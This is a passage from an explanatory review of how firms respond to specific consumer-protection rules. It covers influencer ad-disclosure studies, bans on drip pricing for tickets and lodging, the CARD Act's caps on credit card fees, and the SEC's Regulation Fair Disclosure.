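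An earlier, longer version of the paper, Ershov and Mitchell (2021), describes the method. The researchers started with 6,000 influencers in each country. They kept those with a close match in the other country on topic, starting year, and numbers of posts, likes and comments in 2015, which left 618 Germans and 560 Spaniards. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in Spain from the change in Germany.

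To find labeled ads, the researchers searched captions for words such as "#ad." To find unlabeled ads, they trained four classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, on about 300,000 German posts from 2018. They first deleted the labels so that the classifiers would learn to distinguish labeled ads from other posts by the rest of their wording. They converted each post into 300 numbers representing its average meaning, which let them compare posts in German, Spanish and English. If a post resembled the labeled ads but had no label, they counted it as an unlabeled ad.

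The crackdown raised the share of posts with a label by 9 percentage points, from about 5%. But ads also became more common, by 3.4 to 7.6 points depending on the classifier, and the published article reports the increase as 12%. The total number of posts didn't change detectably, so influencers seem to have replaced ordinary posts with ads. The share of ads among unlabeled posts rose too, by about 2 points with three classifiers and 5.5 with the fourth.

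The averages in the 2021 version suggest that after the crackdown, followers saw about as many hidden ads as before but fewer unlabeled posts overall, so any one unlabeled post was more likely to be an ad. According to one classifier, 1,000 typical posts before the crackdown included 949 without a label, about 255 of which were ads. Adding the estimated effects gives 858 unlabeled posts, about 250 of which were ads. This is a milder result than the one in Rotman Insights Hub's *When ad transparency backfires*, which quotes Mitchell as saying that the number of undisclosed ads in Germany went up relative to Spain.

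Under two other classifiers, the estimated number of hidden ads per 1,000 posts also falls slightly, while under the fourth it rises from 126 to 161. This calculation is rough because it applies average effects to an average influencer. Still, the crackdown probably added more labeled ads than hidden ones.

### How the classifiers could be wrong

The classifiers made many mistakes. In tests, they recognized between 72% and 82% of labeled ads after the labels were removed. Two of the four missed a Kylie Jenner post that had started with "#ad" and offered a discount code. The classifiers could also mistake a sincere recommendation for a paid one.

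Classifier errors that stay constant in both countries mostly cancel out in the comparison. A change in how German influencers wrote would be a bigger problem, because the classifiers were trained on German posts from 2018. They might have found more ads after 2016 partly because later posts resembled the training data. Ershov and Mitchell also identified ads with a fixed list of keywords, such as "promo code" and the names of almost 1,000 brands. This method doesn't have that problem, and it showed a smaller increase in ads, of 1.9 percentage points from a base of 45%.

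The labels used to train the classifiers weren't fully reliable either. In 2018 a Berlin court ruled that influencers might have to label even posts that didn't link directly to a brand. Cautious influencers may therefore have labeled posts that nobody had paid for, which would make a classifier flag too many posts as ads. But some of the unlabeled posts in the training data were probably hidden ads, which would make it flag too few.

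The researchers counted "ambassador," "collaboration" and "gifted" as labels, although the ASA considers them too vague. The ads they counted as unlabeled therefore lacked even a vague label, and followers probably learned very little from some of the labels influencers added after 2016.

### Why labels might lead to more ads

Ershov and Mitchell suggest that labeling some ads makes followers trust the unlabeled posts more, which makes unlabeled ads more valuable. Suppose an influencer publishes 100 posts that sound like ads, of which 90 are paid and 10 are sincere. Followers can't tell them apart, so they give each post a 10% chance of being sincere. If the influencer then labels half of the ads, 10 of the 55 unlabeled posts are sincere, and the chance rises to about 18%.

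Whether this makes advertising more attractive depends on how strongly followers respond to trust. Suppose labeled ads get no likes, and other posts get one like for each percentage point of trust. The 90 ads got 900 likes before, and the 45 unlabeled ones now get about 820, so advertising has become less rewarding. But suppose likes grow with the square of trust, because people ignore posts they feel sure are ads and respond much more to posts they trust a little more. A post that got 10 likes at 10% trust then gets 33 at 18%. The 45 unlabeled ads get almost 1,500 likes in total, which gives the influencer a reason to publish more ads.

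The data give this explanation some support. With one classifier, unlabeled ads got about 70% as many likes as ordinary posts before the crackdown and about as many as ordinary posts afterwards. The changes were smaller with the other classifiers, and some were indistinguishable from zero.

Mitchell offers a simpler possibility in the Rotman article. Likes fell overall, so brands may have needed more ads to get the same attention. Influencer marketing may also have grown faster in Germany than in Spain after 2016 for unrelated reasons. The two countries had followed similar trends until then, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

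The 2021 version also models a regulator that checks only posts containing the word "Sale." If advertising becomes more attractive, influencers also publish more ads that say "Deal" and leave them unlabeled. This resembles displacement, but influencers in the model choose only whether to publish an ad, while the brand chooses the wording. The paper leaves deliberate word choice to future work, so its results don't show that German influencers reworded ads to avoid labeling them.

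### A Spanish law that didn't specify the label

In July 2022, Spain introduced a law requiring influencers with significant income to distinguish advertising from their other content by visual, acoustic or spatial means, but it didn't specify which words to use or where to put them. Instagram's more specific policy required the paid partnership label, which appears above the post, whenever a brand had given the influencer anything of value.

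*Is this an ad?* (Gil Muñana and Sáez-Linero, 2023) examined 903 Instagram posts that mentioned a brand, published by 40 Spanish influencers between February 2022 and March 2023. The share of posts without any label fell from 87% before the law to 62% after it. The share with advertising words in the caption, such as "publi" or "ad," rose by 23 percentage points. The share with Instagram's own label rose by less than one point, and only 7.19% of all the posts had it.

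So most of the new labels were the kind that left influencers the most freedom. Influencers used 47 different advertising words, and 86.86% of these words appeared at the end of the caption. Phones typically show only the first 125 to 150 characters, so many followers would have had to tap the caption to learn that the post was an ad. Like the cleaning spray's pale gray explanation, these labels followed the letter of the rule but not its purpose. Influencers may not have intended this, since people often put hashtags at the end of a caption anyway.

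The study is weaker evidence of what the law caused. Judging from its percentages, only 93 of the posts dated from before the law, and only 12 of those had a label. Twelve labeled posts are far too few to show whether the law changed where influencers put their labels. The study also had no comparison group, so labels might have become more common without the law.

Influencers also mention brands that haven't paid them, so the 62% of posts without a label is not a violation rate. The same problem affects an estimate by Bertaglia and colleagues, who looked at posts by 400 influencers in the United States, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands. They found no label on 74.6% of the posts that tagged a brand known to sponsor influencers, and concluded only that these posts could be undisclosed ads.

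### Did 96% of Twitter ads lack a label?

*How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025) is a much larger attempt to separate hidden ads from sincere mentions of a brand. It uses over 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands, and estimates that 96% of the sponsored posts had no label.

They trained a classifier on labeled ads and on posts containing everyday phrases such as "last night" or "laugh out loud," which they assumed were unpaid. The classifier then flagged 24% of the remaining unlabeled posts as ads. In tests, it had flagged 89.2% of ads and 8.2% of ordinary posts. If s is the true share of ads among the unlabeled posts, the classifier should flag 0.892s + 0.082(1 − s) of these posts. Setting this equal to 0.24 gives an s of just under 20%, or about 19 million unlabeled ads, compared with 773,393 labeled ones.

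The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the classifier wrongly flags only 8.2% of ordinary posts. An unpaid post about new sneakers probably sounds more like an ad than a post about last night does, so the classifier may wrongly flag such posts more often. If it wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary posts, the same calculation would give 5.6 million hidden ads, and 88% of ads would lack a label. At 24%, the calculation would no longer give evidence of hidden ads.

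Ershov and colleagues also produced a deliberately low estimate. They trained a second classifier using randomly chosen unlabeled posts as examples of ordinary posts. Some of these were presumably hidden ads, so the classifier learned to treat some advertising language as ordinary. Even so, they estimated that 82% of ads were unlabeled. This is a lower bound only if labeled ads sound at least as commercial as hidden ones, which the researchers consider likely but can't test directly.

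A survey also tested whether people could recognize ads without labels. Shown real Twitter ads with the labels removed, 34% of respondents failed to identify the posts as sponsored, so a missing label probably misleads a substantial minority of people.

In December 2019 the FTC told influencers to put the label at the beginning of a post. In the Twitter data, most labels had been near the end, and placement changed sharply for only nine of the 268 brands. The share of these nine brands' ads without a label also fell, by about 39 percentage points compared with other brands. This suggests they weren't gaming the rule by moving the label forward on some ads and dropping it from others. The nine, which included Best Buy, Foot Locker and Disney, may simply be more careful about rules in general.

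### Vague labels, hidden labels and no labels

In its recent audits, the ASA distinguishes between inadequate labels and missing ones. For its 2025 report, the regulator used software and human reviewers to check posts from a random sample of 212 British influencer accounts on Instagram and TikTok. It found 769 likely ads from 2024, of which 57% had an adequate label. The audit also covered two groups of accounts that the ASA had monitored or received complaints about. Across all three groups, 82% of the ads without an adequate label had no label at all. If the same was true of the random sample, about 35% of its ads had no label and only 8% had an inadequate one.

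The ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026) found much worse results among 276 travel ads from November 2025. Only 20% had an adequate label, 11% had a vague or badly placed one, and 69% had none. The ASA chose travel because travel influencers had done badly in the previous audit, so these figures don't describe influencers in general.

Both audits probably overstate compliance. Reviewers can easily find labeled ads, but they have to recognize unlabeled ones from clues such as discount codes, and they will miss those without any. The ASA also gave influencers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

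Some of what the auditors found does look like gaming. The inadequate labels on travel ads included "PR," "hosted," "invite" and "a f," presumably short for "affiliate." Of 143 ads by travel influencers, 50 sent readers to blogs with affiliate links that the influencers hadn't disclosed upfront. But neither audit shows displacement, because neither counts vague labels before and after the ASA ruled against particular ones. Some influencers may also think "gifted" is an honest description of a free hotel stay.

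In its *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing Summary Report* (2026), the ASA promises a clearer guide for influencers. This could help those who label posts "gifted" in good faith, but it would do little about unlabeled ads, except where creators don't realize that a free trip counts as payment.

An influencer who doesn't expect to get caught breaking a rule has little reason to put effort into gaming it. Ershov and colleagues report that the FTC had fined no influencers and only one brand, the tea company Teami, which paid $1 million. The agency learns of most cases through complaints, so smaller accounts run little risk. Ha, Ali and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 influencers in 44 countries for *Factors Influencing Sponsorship Disclosure and Attitudes Toward Problematic Digital Marketing Practices*. Those with more than 10,000 followers were twice as likely to disclose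 sponsorships directly as those with fewer. This may be because larger accounts attract more scrutiny, but they may also have more professional clients, and influencers told the researchers that clients' expectations affected what they disclosed.

German influencers, who faced a real risk of fines, also placed their labels better. Bertaglia and colleagues found that these influencers usually put an advertising word at the start of the caption, while most labels in the other three countries were hashtags, which tend to come at the end. By October 2018, 35% of the German posts had a label, far more than in the other countries. But just 17% of the German accounts produced 80% of the country's labeled posts.

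## Where do hidden fees go when drip pricing is banned?

Drip pricing means advertising a low price and adding mandatory fees later in the purchase. Ticket buyers learn the full price before they pay, but often only on the last page. They may believe the lower price for only a few minutes, but in that time they choose a seat and decide whether to go.

Since May 2025, American ticket sellers and hotels have had to show the full price from the start. In the best-documented response, one large seller dropped a fee and raised others, and the total shown to buyers now includes those higher fees.

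### What late fees did to StubHub's customers

The ticket resale site StubHub measured how much drip pricing was worth to it. Starting in January 2014, it showed every visitor the full price upfront. Then, for about ten days in August 2015, it hid fees until checkout for a randomly chosen half of its American visitors. The fee was about 15% of the ticket price, plus any shipping charge.

Suppose a ticket is listed at $100 plus a 15% fee, and a fan wants to spend no more than $105. If the site shows the full price from the start, the fan sees $115 and looks for something cheaper. If it adds the fee late, the fan sees $100, picks the seat and logs in before learning that it costs $115. The fan can still leave, or look for a ticket listed at $91, which comes to just under $105 with the fee. But some fans will pay the $115 because they already think of the seat as theirs or don't want to search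 again.

Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, found that visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21% more during the experiment. They were 14% more likely to buy a ticket, and those who bought spent about 5% more, often on seats closer to the stage. Many changed their minds when the fee appeared. Only 19% of those who reached the last page completed the purchase, versus 33% of those who saw the full price from the start. But so many more people reached that page that sales still rose.

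Experience protected buyers only a little. Among people who had visited StubHub at least ten times, showing fees late still raised spending by 15%. Buyers who had seen the fees late were also slightly less likely than other buyers to stop using the site over the next year, so StubHub had little reason to worry about its reputation. After the experiment, it began showing fees late across the whole site.

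Hiding a fee until checkout doesn't always work this well. Blake and colleagues discuss a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More customers started to buy a ticket, but more of them dropped out when they saw the surcharge, and the two effects canceled out. The results may differ because a cinema customer usually has one film and one price in mind, whereas a StubHub customer who rejects a seat at checkout has to compare dozens of others again.

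### Why competition may not end it

Before the experiment, StubHub had shown full prices for more than a year and a half, then stopped. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) use an economic model to suggest why honest prices can fail to attract customers. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and phone calls when they book, but each ends up spending $20 on them. The extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the room price down to $80, at which the hotel just covers its costs.

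Now a rival offers rooms for $100 with free extras and warns everyone about the first hotel's charges. A guest who hears the warning can still book the $80 room and avoid the extras, for example by taking a taxi instead of renting a car and parking it. If the guest counts the inconvenience as a $10 cost, the stay costs $90, less than the rival's $100. The rival has paid for a campaign that helps the other hotel's guests but doesn't persuade them to switch. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing."

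The result depends on what share of guests overlook the extras. If 60% do, the hotel earns an average of $12 per guest from them and charges $88 for the room. An informed guest pays $98 in total, including $10 to avoid the extras, so the rival loses. If only 40% do, the room costs $92, the informed guest's total is $102, and the rival wins. The threshold is the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, here $10/$20, or half of all guests.

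A mandatory ticket fee is different because customers can't avoid it by planning ahead. In a footnote on this case, Gabaix and Laibson find that hidden prices are the only stable outcome as long as warnings don't reach every unaware customer. For example, an informed hotel guest doesn't care whether a room costs $100, or $80 plus a compulsory $20 fee, but an unaware guest always picks the $80 room. A seller who shows the full price therefore loses unaware customers without gaining informed ones.

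The model also implies that a ban on drip pricing should raise the first price shoppers see, even if nobody pays more in total. In a competitive market, firms had been using part of the hidden fee to lower the advertised price.

### What the American rule requires

The FTC's fees rule, which took effect on May 12, 2025, covers live-event tickets and short-term lodging, including hotels and vacation rentals. Any business that displays a price for one of these must clearly disclose the total price, meaning the most a customer must pay, including all mandatory fees. The seller may leave taxes and other government charges, shipping, and optional extras out of this total. The total must be more prominent than any other price, except the final amount at checkout. The rule also prohibits misrepresenting any fee, including its purpose and whether it is refundable.

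For example, a resort that charges $199 a night plus a mandatory $39 resort fee must now advertise $238. It may still charge the $39 and list it separately in smaller type. The FTC said when it announced the rule that it was not prohibiting any type or amount of fee. Limits on credit card fees, by contrast, restrict the charge itself. The agency predicted that the rule would save consumers up to 53 million hours a year spent searching for the real price, but it made no similar estimate of how much fees would fall.

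The rule requires sellers to advertise a total price and doesn't list forbidden fees, so renaming a resort fee doesn't remove it from the advertised price. To keep a charge out of the total, a seller has to make it optional, disguise it as a tax or shipping cost, or replace it with something that isn't a fee.

The FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees Frequently Asked Questions*, which gives staff views that don't bind the agency, rules out several of these workarounds. A fee is mandatory if the seller adds it through a pre-checked box, or if a hotel waives it only for guests who notice and complain. A charge for towels is mandatory because guests reasonably expect towels with a room. A handling charge doesn't count as shipping. An online seller must include a 3% credit card surcharge in the total if it offers no other practical way to pay, but a comedy club that also takes cash at its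 box office can leave the surcharge out.

### What the rule leaves open

Four kinds of charge could still mislead customers without clearly breaking the requirement to show the total price. Evidence that firms have turned to them since May 2025 is limited.

| Variant | Position under the federal rule | Evidence since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Optional extras that are hard to refuse | Pre-checked boxes make an extra mandatory, but repeated requests may not | Only predicted |
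| Mandatory fees in other sectors | Outside the rule, though the general ban on deception applies | Allegations about apartment rents, but no sign of a shift caused by the rule |
| Vague fee names | Misrepresenting a fee is illegal, and FTC staff advise against names like "service fee" | Ticketmaster raised service fees after dropping another fee |
| Card holds | Probably outside the total price, because a hold isn't a charge | Only predicted |

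A ticket seller could offer insurance on every page until the buyer gives in, much as Willis found banks doing with overdraft coverage. Researchers could test for this by comparing the share of buyers who added insurance before and after the rule, ideally against the change over the same period in a sector the rule doesn't cover.

Those sectors are numerous because the FTC first proposed a rule for all industries and then narrowed it to two, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Issues FAQs on Fees Rule* (2025). In December 2025, the apartment company Greystar agreed to a $24 million settlement over allegations that it had left mandatory fees out of its advertised rents (Gilman, *Unfair or Deceptive Rental Housing Fee Practices*, 2026). The FTC has since asked for comments on a separate rule for rental housing.

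The Greystar case shows that the federal rule doesn't cover rental housing, but not that the rule pushed hidden fees into it. A landlord who hid fees before the rule on concerts and hotels took effect in May 2025, and kept hiding them afterwards, wasn't responding to the rule. State laws fill part of the gap. California, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Virginia and several other states require sellers to show full prices for most consumer goods and services, according to Reuters' *State Attorneys General and Continued Enforcement Against 'Junk Fees' in 2026* (2026).

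A card hold is money that a hotel blocks on a guest's credit or debit card as security and later releases. A guest who expects to pay $238 and finds another $200 unavailable has in practice been misled about the cost of the trip, even if the $200 comes back within a week. New York City's new hotel rule, which builds on the federal one, also targets deceptive card holds. This blocks a likely workaround in advance, but it doesn't show that hotels were increasing their holds to make up for lost fees.

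### Where Ticketmaster's order fee went

The clearest account of how a firm responded comes from Ticketmaster's contracts with publicly owned venues. Adams (2026), reporting for The Guardian, obtained the contracts for 26 venues through public records requests. Nearly all described an order processing fee, which Ticketmaster added once per order at checkout. Ticketmaster dropped this fee to comply with the new state and federal rules, and at least eight venues amended their contracts to raise other fees.

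Ticketmaster told the Findlay Toyota Center in Arizona, "we must adjust fees to offset the revenue loss." The venue replaced a $6 fee on each order with an extra $2 on each ticket. Someone who buys one ticket saves $4, someone who buys three pays the same as before, and someone who buys five pays $4 more. If the average order is about three tickets, the change recovers all of the lost revenue.

In Sacramento, Ticketmaster raised its share from $3.45 to $4.25 a ticket when California's law took effect in 2024. At least 18 of its venue contracts already let it renegotiate fees if a charge became illegal.

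This looks like almost complete displacement in dollars, but the displacement rate measures false beliefs. A buyer who sees the full price on the first page isn't mistaken about it, whether the extra $2 is in the service fee or the ticket itself. So the displacement rate for beliefs about the price is zero if Ticketmaster shows the total everywhere, as it says it has since May 2025.

Buyers may still be wrong about what a fee pays for. John Newman, a former FTC economist, told The Guardian that Ticketmaster might still be charging the old fee under another name, which could violate the provision against misrepresenting fees. Whether that deceives buyers depends on what they think a "service fee" pays for, and many probably have no definite idea. Ticketmaster says its fees cover the real costs of events, and that venues set and keep most of the service fees.

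Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, publicly supported a requirement to show full prices, and its chief financial officer told investors in 2023 that this would not materially affect the business. That fits the hotel model. If only one firm shows full prices, it loses unaware customers to rivals, but a mandate removes this disadvantage. Ticketmaster is also less exposed to comparison shopping than most firms. It is the exclusive ticket seller for about 80% of the country's venues, according to The Guardian, so a fan who dislikes the total usually can't buy the same ticket from another primary seller.

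Shearer (2026), in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, estimates that service charges and professional resellers' markups together add more than $11 billion a year to what Americans pay, and argues that excessive service fees are themselves an unfair practice. Full compliance with the federal rule wouldn't resolve that complaint, because the rule regulates how sellers display fees and doesn't limit their size.

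Sellers can also show different shoppers different totals. Backman reports in *StubHub ticket pricing raises questions about fairness and what concertgoers really pay* that NBC News asked nine volunteers to order the same Harry Styles ticket on StubHub, and they saw different prices. Each shopper may have seen an accurate total but wrongly assumed that everyone else saw the same one. The FTC staff's guidance allows sellers to adjust prices to demand as long as the price information isn't misleading, but its examples don't cover charging different people different prices. Nine orders are too few to show how common this practice is, and without similar tests from before May 2025, there is no reason to blame the rule.

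### Allegations of plain violation

The main enforcement cases concern sellers who allegedly didn't show the full price at all. In April 2026, StubHub agreed to pay $10 million to settle charges that it broke the fees rule in the first three days after the rule took effect. The FTC alleged that StubHub's first two price displays often left out mandatory fees, and that the third listed the fees without adding them up. The National Football League released its schedule during those three days, and demand for tickets was high.

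StubHub neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to pay $10 million for failing to disclose full price* (2026). On the evening of May 12, 2025, it told a customer that its teams were working on the update, and Money reported that the change was in place the next day. The FTC's case covers purchases through May 14. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, accused the company of choosing to "slow-walk compliance," according to Bloomberg Law's *Stubhub to Pay $10 Million in FTC Ticket Prices Case* (2026). If showing fees late in checkout still raised spending by roughly the 21% that the company measured in 2015, even a few days' delay in a busy week was valuable. But the same evidence would also fit a seller that was simply late with a software update.

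The FTC and seven states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster in September 2025. Their complaint alleges that Ticketmaster hid mandatory fees, sometimes as much as 44% of the total price, until the last step of the purchase. It also alleges that the company let ticket brokers get around per-buyer ticket limits. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2026 (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). The ruling allows the two sides to start gathering evidence from each other but does not establish that the allegations are true. Ticketmaster says the lawsuit is misguided.

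Live Nation has responded to the pricing allegation by saying that it complies with the fees rule. It may, but Reuters describes the drip pricing in the complaint as historic, so the allegation seems to rest on the general ban on deception, which long predates the rule.

StubHub allegedly broke a new, specific rule and Ticketmaster an old, general one, so neither case is about letter compliance. The shifted fees in the venue contracts come closer, but they would qualify only if the new fees mislead people about their purpose. New York City's provision on card holds addresses a tactic that the federal rule leaves out, though it isn't a case against anyone.

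### Prices before and after

Britain banned drip pricing in April 2025, and its law covers more than tickets and lodging. Shortly before the ban, the consumer group Which? checked music events on five large ticket sites and found that fees could add 20% or more to the face value. Most sites included some fees in the first price and mentioned that others would follow, but only Dice included them all.

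Which?'s *Event tickets* also reported that Ticketmaster's final checkout page gave buyers just over three minutes to consider the fees before a timer ran out. A ban on revealing fees late in checkout doesn't by itself remove the timer. Repeating these checks on the same five sites, with the original results as a baseline for the British law, would show whether fees still appear late and whether the sites now pressure buyers more in other ways.

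The best before-and-after study of prices, *Cleanin' It Up* (Tran, Madio and colleagues, 2026), examines an earlier change in Europe. In January 2019, under pressure from the European Commission, Airbnb began showing users in the EU the full price in search results. Users elsewhere still saw the nightly price without the host's cleaning fee. The study followed London listings through 2018 and 2019. If hosts had kept cleaning fees high only because guests couldn't see them in search results, the hosts who depended most on European guests should have cut their fees most.

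Compared with other hosts, those hosts lowered their cleaning fees by only about 65 pence, or 1–1.5% of the average fee. Experienced hosts with Airbnb's "Superhost" status cut theirs by about £1. So most of the hidden charge remained in the cleaning fee but became visible.

Some nightly prices rose as well. Once displayed prices included cleaning fees, some listings looked cheaper relative to similar ones nearby than they had before. Tran and colleagues found that hosts of the quarter of listings that improved most in this comparison raised their nightly prices by 6–7% relative to other hosts. Superhosts did not, and neither did hosts in New York, where fees stayed hidden.

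The hosts who raised their nightly prices had probably been comparing them with competitors' advertised prices, without noticing that those competitors charged more in total. Once full prices made the difference visible, they raised their own, and guests lost a bargain even though no one had misled them. These hosts are unlikely to have been moving cleaning fees into the base price, because the listings that looked cheaper under full prices had low cleaning fees for their area, and many had none.

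## When do specific rules work, and what stops firms from working around them?

When Ticketmaster dropped its order fee, several venues raised other fees to replace the money. Congress limited credit card fees in 2009, but a study of 160 million card accounts found no sign that banks recovered the lost fees from their customers in other ways. Bankers had predicted that they would, and critics of such laws argue that limiting one fee leads firms to raise others.

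### Limits on credit card fees

The 2009 law, the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act, set specific rules. From February 2010, a bank could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, it generally couldn't charge more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of the customer's previous six payments had also been late.

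*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) used monthly records from eight large banks to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. The two kinds of card are otherwise much alike. Banks check the owner's personal credit score for both, and the owner's personal assets guarantee the debt. Fees on both had moved together before the law, so business cards are a good guide to what would have happened to consumer cards without it.

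| Fees as a yearly share of the average balance | Credit score below 660 | Credit score of 660 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Over-limit fees before the law | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Change due to the law | −3.3 points | −0.3 points |
| Late fees before the law | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Change due to the law | −1.5 points | −0.3 points |
| All fees before the law | 14.7% | 3.2% |
| Change due to the law | −5.3 points | −0.5 points |
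| Saving per account per year | $58 | $8 |

Across all customers, the law reduced the yearly cost of borrowing by 1.6% of balances. Applied to the whole American market, that comes to $11.9 billion a year.

Banks lost the most fee income on customers with low credit scores, but interest charges on those accounts didn't rise relative to those on business cards. The best estimate is that banks recovered about zero percent of the lost fees through interest, though the data are compatible with a share as high as 61%. A low-score customer who saved $58 in fees might have paid up to $35 more in interest, but the study rules out a full offset. Other fees didn't rise detectably, and neither credit limits nor balances fell. The figures for new accounts were too noisy to show whether banks had become less willing to issue cards.

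Banks did charge the higher fees that the rules still allowed. In August 2010, $25 late fees replaced $40 ones almost one for one. All customers seem to have started with a clean record that month, so banks could at first charge only $25. As more customers paid late a second time, banks charged them $35, and by November the $35 fee was more common than the $25 fee.

### Why the fees didn't come back

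Agarwal and colleagues argue that a limit on one fee saves customers money only if they overlook that fee to some extent and competition is imperfect. Suppose a bank's credit card charges 20% interest, plus fees that cost the typical customer another 5% of the balance. If customers compare cards by the total, the bank can drop the fees, charge 25% interest and lose no customers. If they look only at the interest rate, the card seems much more expensive at 25%, and many will go elsewhere.

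Competition matters because it can push firms to give up their profit from hidden fees by lowering their upfront prices. The hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's example sells rooms below cost and makes up the difference on parking and phone calls, so it would have to raise its room rate if it lost that income. Card issuers had more room to absorb a loss of fees. Before the law, during a financial crisis, they earned a profit of 7.9% of balances on customers with credit scores below 620.

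In the two-tactic model, the substitute was expensive for banks because customers could see it. Another hidden fee would have cost them less, but the CARD Act blocked some of those too. It banned fees for not using a card, as well as "double-cycle billing," in which a bank charged interest based on two months' balances instead of one. It also restricted interest rate increases on existing accounts, which may partly explain why banks didn't make up for the lost fees. This can't be the full explanation, because banks had more freedom to set rates on new accounts, and interest there didn't rise enough to replace the fees either.

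The CARD Act also had an easier target than a ban on words does. The word "light" on a cigarette pack harms smokers only through what it leads them to believe, and a gold pack may lead them to believe the same thing. A $40 late fee costs the customer $40 whatever the bank calls it, so capping the fee removes part of the harm directly.

Over-limit fees fell almost to zero in February 2010, when banks began to need customers' consent to charge them. Most banks kept letting customers exceed their limits but stopped charging for it. Banks also needed consent for overdraft fees on debit cards, but there Willis found them wearing customers down until they agreed. Agarwal and colleagues don't explain this contrast. From August, an over-limit fee also couldn't exceed the amount by which the customer was over the limit, so a customer who overspent by $5 could owe at most $5. This cap came too late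 to cause the fall in February, unless banks acted in anticipation, but it may have helped keep the fees low, because banks had little reason to spend money on getting consent for such small fees.

The same law also required the notice on card statements about paying off the balance in three years, but this disclosure did far less than the fee limits. The share of customers paying about the amount needed to finish in three years rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. This saved customers at most $57 million a year, about a two-hundredth of what the fee limits saved.

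The study covers less than two years after the fee limits began, so banks may have invented new fees later. But a cap on the fees merchants pay when customers use debit cards also worked fairly well. Banks recovered only about 30% of the lost revenue, according to a 2014 study that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Both laws restrict what banks may charge, so they are weak evidence that a ban on a misleading phrase would work as well.

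### General clauses

Regulators can't cap a false belief the way they cap a late fee, so they usually deal with substitutes through a general clause, such as the CARD Act's requirement that penalty fees be "reasonable and proportional." A bank can be fairly confident that a $25 late fee is legal, but if it invents a new penalty, it has to consider whether a regulator will find it reasonable. The study can't show how much this clause contributed, because it took effect together with the dollar limits.

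Under a general clause, however, the regulator has to argue each case, and large firms can afford to contest it. The FDA had broad wording to use against cigarette makers, but the gold packs stayed on sale. Honest firms may also avoid saying things that are true and useful because they can't be sure what the clause prohibits.

Much also depends on how courts read the clause, as a dispute over stock market disclosure shows. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure. The regulation bars company officials from giving important information to selected investors or analysts without also making it public. The SEC listed seven kinds of information that were more likely to count as important, but the ban was general. The SEC thought officials could break the ban by implication, and in 2003 it penalized the drug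 company Schering-Plough over what its chief executive had conveyed through "spoken language, tone, emphasis, and demeanor."

The software company Siebel Systems challenged this approach, as *Implicit Communication and Enforcement of Corporate Disclosure Regulation* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2020) describes. In April 2003 the company's chief executive publicly compared the economy to "the apocalypse" and said that sales would improve only if the economy did. Two days later, the chief financial officer told investors at private meetings that business was "better" and that the list of likely sales was growing, without mentioning the economy. An employee of Morgan Stanley, which hosted one of the meetings, told a client that "the body language was positive." Investors who had attended bought shares, and the price rose 8% the next day.

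A federal court dismissed the SEC's case in September 2005 after finding the officer's private statements equivalent in substance to the company's public ones. Ali and colleagues call this a literal reading because the court looked at the words and largely ignored the tone. But the court thought the SEC had read the statements too closely, and that examining the tense of every verb would force company spokespeople to become "linguistic experts."

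### What managers did after the ruling

The ruling made it safer for managers to hint. *The Effect of Corporate Disclosure Regulation on Managers’ Private Communications* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they hinted more, using 3,065 stocks in the year before and the year after the ruling. Researchers have no records of private meetings, so the study used analysts' forecasts and recommendations instead. If managers tell analysts more in private, analysts' reports should contain more news and move share prices more. The study left out reports issued within two days after a company's own announcements, because those reports might only repeat public news.

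After the ruling, the extra price movement around analysts' reports grew by 0.09 percentage points a day. For comparison, companies' own announcements added only 0.76 points. There was no significant change around two made-up ruling dates, or for foreign companies that trade in the United States but are exempt from the regulation. The increase was larger when analysts mentioned a recent meeting with management, although only about 2% of reports did.

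The regulation had reduced private disclosure when it took effect, but after the ruling private disclosure rose to a level that Ali and colleagues could not distinguish from the one before the regulation. The increase lasted about five years. Its average over ten years was less than half its average over the first five, so little of it probably remained in the second five. The SEC brought almost no cases under the regulation for four years after the ruling, then started again in September 2009, which may be why the effect faded.

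The study's main limitation is that it infers what managers said indirectly, from analysts' reports. Some of the increase was probably also legal, because managers are allowed to share minor facts that an experienced analyst can combine with others. Consistent with this, the effect was weaker for new analysts, who have fewer facts to combine.

It is also unclear which effect of the ruling mattered. The court narrowed what counted as a violation, but the defeat also seems to have discouraged the SEC from bringing cases of any kind. Either change would make managers less careful. The researchers asked lawyers who advise companies on the regulation to explain the increase, and the 60 whose answers they used thought hints and tone were a more likely explanation than explicit facts. One told an interviewer that managers were "not going to get hung by the body language." This supports the idea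 that managers did more of what the court no longer counted as a violation, but the lawyers were explaining a result that the researchers had already described to them.

In the two-tactic model, the ruling corresponds to a lower expected penalty for the unlisted tactic. The text of the regulation did not change, so a general clause can lose much of its effect without anyone amending it.

### Updating the list

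Regulators can also add each new tactic to the list as it appears. This keeps the advantages of a clear rule, but firms usually act before regulators do. Willis writes that the process of making disclosure and design rules ties regulators to "slow, circumscribed responses."

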